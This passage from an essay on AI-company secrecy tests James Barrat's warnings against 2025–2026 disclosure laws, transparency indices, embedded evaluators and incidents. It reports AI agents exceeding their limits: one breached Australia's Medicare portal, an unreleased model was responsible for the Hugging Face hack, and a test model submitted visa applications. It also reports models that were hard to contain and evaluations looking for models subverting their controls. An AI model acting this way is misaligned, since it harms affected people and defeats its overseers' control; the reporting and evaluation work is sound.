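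The conflict is sharper over open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book compares releasing open-source code to publishing plans for a nuclear bomb. This is nearly the reverse of Barrat's remark in 2017 that fission should not have been developed in secret. The two positions are compatible if transparency means telling the public and regulators what a system can do and how it has failed, while keeping the system itself from people who would misuse it, but Barrat's brief call for transparency doesn't make that distinction.

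Commercial haste explains much of both complaints. A company in a hurry has reason to hide its methods from rivals while it works and to release its product first. In either case, outsiders can't test the system before the company commits itself, and requiring such tests would answer both complaints. But even a company with no rivals might hide a dangerous method for good reasons, or keep quiet about an accident to avoid embarrassment.

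The public race is also a reason to doubt that sharing information would slow developers down. Rivals can now see from each major release roughly how far a competitor has gotten, and by Barrat's own account they are still racing. Openness between companies may help them share safety methods, but it probably won't lead any of them to wait.

### Reviews of the 2025 book and a 2026 interview

Reviewers of *The Intelligence Explosion* (Barrat, 2025) disagreed about how well Barrat had argued his case. Kirkus Reviews called the book "gripping" and praised its plentiful notes, which fill 37 pages according to the library catalog entry. Publishers Weekly wrote that the book "frightens more than it convinces" and includes few alternative perspectives. The same review quotes Barrat as saying he doesn't "think we're going to make it".

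Peter McCluskey made a similar criticism of the first book in 2014, calling Barrat "insufficiently curious" about why many self-described AI experts disagreed with him. The fault matters more in the second book, which accuses particular companies of recklessness and so should address their reasons for releasing models early. Some Goodreads readers also found the second book repetitive, and one thought it sounded at times like a conspiracy theory, although another noted that Barrat gives a chapter to AI's benefits.

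Some of the experts who endorsed the book were more hopeful or more cautious than Barrat. Omohundro, whose ideas Barrat has used since 2013, wrote that he believed the problems had solutions. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought AGI might still be decades away, but agreed that people were unprepared for it. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, came closest to Barrat's original warning. He wrote that people in AI laboratories understand that they are putting society at risk, while the rest of society "doesn't realize what is going on". On this view, even when everyone can use AI systems, the public does not know how worried their builders are.

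Barrat returned to the subject in March 2026, in an hour-long conversation with the AI ethics consultant Ben Byford. The topics listed for Byford and Barrat (2026), *109. Intelligence explosion with James Barrat*, include the alignment problem, "profit over responsibility", the super rich and AI regulation. The list doesn't include secrecy, but it is short and ends with "much more".

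## How far the AI companies of 2025 and 2026 fit the warning

The companies that Barrat criticized in 2025 openly say they want to build AGI. OpenAI put the aim in its charter in 2018, and Google DeepMind and Meta have also stated it publicly. A company that announces this goal can still hide how close it is to reaching it, how it builds its models and what has gone wrong, and Barrat's warning now applies mainly to secrecy about these matters.

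### Counting AGI projects

When Barrat wrote his first book, nobody knew how many groups were trying to build AGI. Seth Baum, who had reviewed the book for Scientific American, later tried to find out. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects, most of which published some of their code. Baum repeated the search with two colleagues at his Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 active projects with a presence in 37 countries.

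Both surveys relied on published information such as websites, academic papers and news articles. For the second, the team also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. A project counted as active if it had shown any sign of activity in the previous three years, even a blog post.

Most of the increase came from better search methods. Using them, Fitzgerald and colleagues found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so Baum had missed more than a third. Only seven of the 25 projects he missed offered code for download, compared with 25 of the 45 he found. Projects that publish are easier to find, so a survey of this kind probably makes the field look more open than it is. Even so, by 2020 only 33 of the 72 projects offered code for download, while five gave it on request and 34 offered none.

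Six of the missing projects could not have turned up in 2017 because their websites went online later. They may have been in "stealth mode" or just slow to set up a website. Fitzgerald and colleagues reasoned that about six projects were probably also invisible in 2020. That figure is best treated as a minimum because it is based on projects that eventually became public. Barrat was right that some companies worked in secret, but none of the six has since led the field.

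Google developed and published the design behind today's chatbots. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes the transformer, a neural network that relates every word in a passage to every other word at once, whereas earlier networks read the words in order. The transformer made it practical to train on far more text. OpenAI adopted the design for its GPT models the following year, and the T in ChatGPT stands for "transformer". Although this published work did the most to speed up the field, Google Brain, where several of the inventors worked, is not among the 72 projects, probably because the survey left out deep-learning groups unless they said they were trying to build AGI.

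### Models the public cannot use

Companies have become more guarded since then. An unreleased model is one that a company has built and may use itself but has not offered to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates to her. They said that the models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

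The sources are anonymous, but the companies have confirmed part of their account by publicizing what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. This is closer to Barrat's 2013 warning than anything he could point to at the time, except that the public knows the models exist. The public learns about them from employees who talk to reporters and from the successes that companies choose to announce.

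Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would end the hasty releases Barrat complained about in his later work, but it would leave the most capable AI with the small group he never wanted to trust with it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

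The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a rough measure of disclosure for released models. It scores companies out of 100 on what they make public about their main model, including its training data, its risks and how people use it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Some of the fall comes from new questions and from companies not graded before, such as Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, so the drop overstates how much any one company changed.

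IBM came first with 95. Twelve years earlier, in Matt Miller's paraphrase, Barrat had praised it for being transparent about Watson. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that these two share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. It concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it. Customers seem to matter too, since corporate buyers can demand answers that people using free chatbots can't. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses, as IBM does, earn around five times as many points as the rest on questions about how they build their models.

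AI companies could easily supply some of the missing information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that "the public deserves to know what is going on". *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) points out that the companies could start by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model, which they already know.

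Safe Superintelligence is not in the index. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company with two partners in June 2024 and announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. That September, Reuters reported that the company had raised $1 billion and had about ten employees. By April 2025 investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product and had told the public almost nothing about its methods.

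Sutskever's company is the closest match to Barrat's stealth company, but it's an awkward example for him because Sutskever said he would sell nothing along the way in order to escape the commercial pressure that Barrat blames for haste. Outsiders can't tell whether this has made the work any safer. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it was.

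### Laws and voluntary promises

In 2013 no law required an AI company to tell anyone about its most advanced work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and manage severe risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including unreleased ones, but the public has no right to see these summaries.

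New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so.

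Revenue is a poor guide to which companies are hiding something dangerous. California's main duties for AI companies have the same $500 million revenue threshold as New York's, so they don't apply to a rich startup with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence was such a startup in 2025, and the duties wouldn't have applied to the secretive startups that Barrat described in 2013 either.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts the testing of models outside the law. If they are right, the Act is weakest during testing, when outsiders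 know least about the models.

The US government has so far relied on promises. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a September 2026 accord in which six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that each has since promised to hire an external auditor by December 31. That promise is voluntary, and the audits themselves have no deadline.

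Members of Congress have proposed oversight much closer to the inspections Barrat had in mind when he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under the toughest, the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve. Congress has passed none of the three, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after passage.

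### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to see a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this was too late to catch some of the worst problems, because a company may have been using the model internally for months. Its example is the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An unreleased model was responsible, and the trouble began much earlier in development than the usual tests. Apollo sells evaluations, so it gains from this argument, but the example supports it.

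In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, nearly the same access as its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The comparison overstates METR's independence, since a bank can't ask its examiners to leave and Anthropic presumably could.

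OpenAI followed a month later with narrower terms. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company names four outside groups: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests catch behavior such as deception.

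Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge, though he welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. But being voluntary also makes the pilot weaker as oversight, because OpenAI can set the terms of the evaluators' next visit.

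OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research allows Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its reports should be able to tell how much Apollo couldn't examine. Google never offered anything comparable for the ethics board it promised when it bought DeepMind.

### Accidents that came out late

In his 2013 argument, Barrat said little about accidents, because nobody had yet built an AI that could cause a serious one by itself. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs or using websites, as well as answering questions. Most of the cases dated from May or June.

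In June one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Anthropic has had accidents too. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that one of its test models submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and that this prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force.

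Nineteen published cases are hard to reconcile with total secrecy. They also show that a company can eventually be fairly open but still leave the victim uninformed for months. The new state laws might not have helped Australia much. California's 15-day deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, which the law defines mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. The reports also go to officials in California. Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents the companies have noticed but not published.

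### Whether openness makes AI safer

Barrat's remedy in 2013 was for AI makers to share what they knew about safety. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness about safety methods and goals was probably good, but that openness about code and scientific results could narrow the gap between competitors. The smaller a developer's lead, the less time it has to stop and run more tests before a rival catches up.

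Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) had already turned this into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses how much safety, *s*, to apply, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The leader can then apply a safety level of only 0.2, because with any more the rival could overtake it by cutting its own precautions, and this leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster.

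Armstrong and colleagues found that, in their model, the danger grew as teams learned more about each other's capabilities and their own. This is nearly the opposite of the argument Barrat borrowed from Vernor Vinge, in which developers hurry because they don't know how far along the others are. The result doesn't disprove that argument, because the teams in the model judge the odds correctly, whereas Barrat argued that frightened people would assume the worst. In the model, every gain in safety is also an equal loss of speed, which isn't true of a safety method that a competitor hands over for free.

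OpenAI's history contains evidence for both sides. It started in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. Within weeks, Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the emails in 2024, after Musk sued it.

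OpenAI said publicly in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and the emails show that its leaders had expected this from the beginning. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so freely. Bostrom's argument makes that position defensible. But a company that wanted only to protect its profits would have withheld the same details, and readers of the report could not tell whether competition or safety mattered more.

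The best recent case for secrecy concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet traffic private. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some current cryptographic methods while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they won't publish how they found the weaknesses.

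Publishing the technique would have given it to criminals before anyone could replace the vulnerable systems. Security researchers routinely hold back such details until a repair is ready. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid, so the public didn't have to rely entirely on the companies' word. Barrat complained about powerful work that no outsider could check, but in this case governments could check the work while the method stayed secret.

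Secrecy of this kind may not last long. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third could too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best models that anyone can download only about four months behind the best closed models on sale, though they are presumably further behind unreleased ones. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to safer methods in the first half of 2027.
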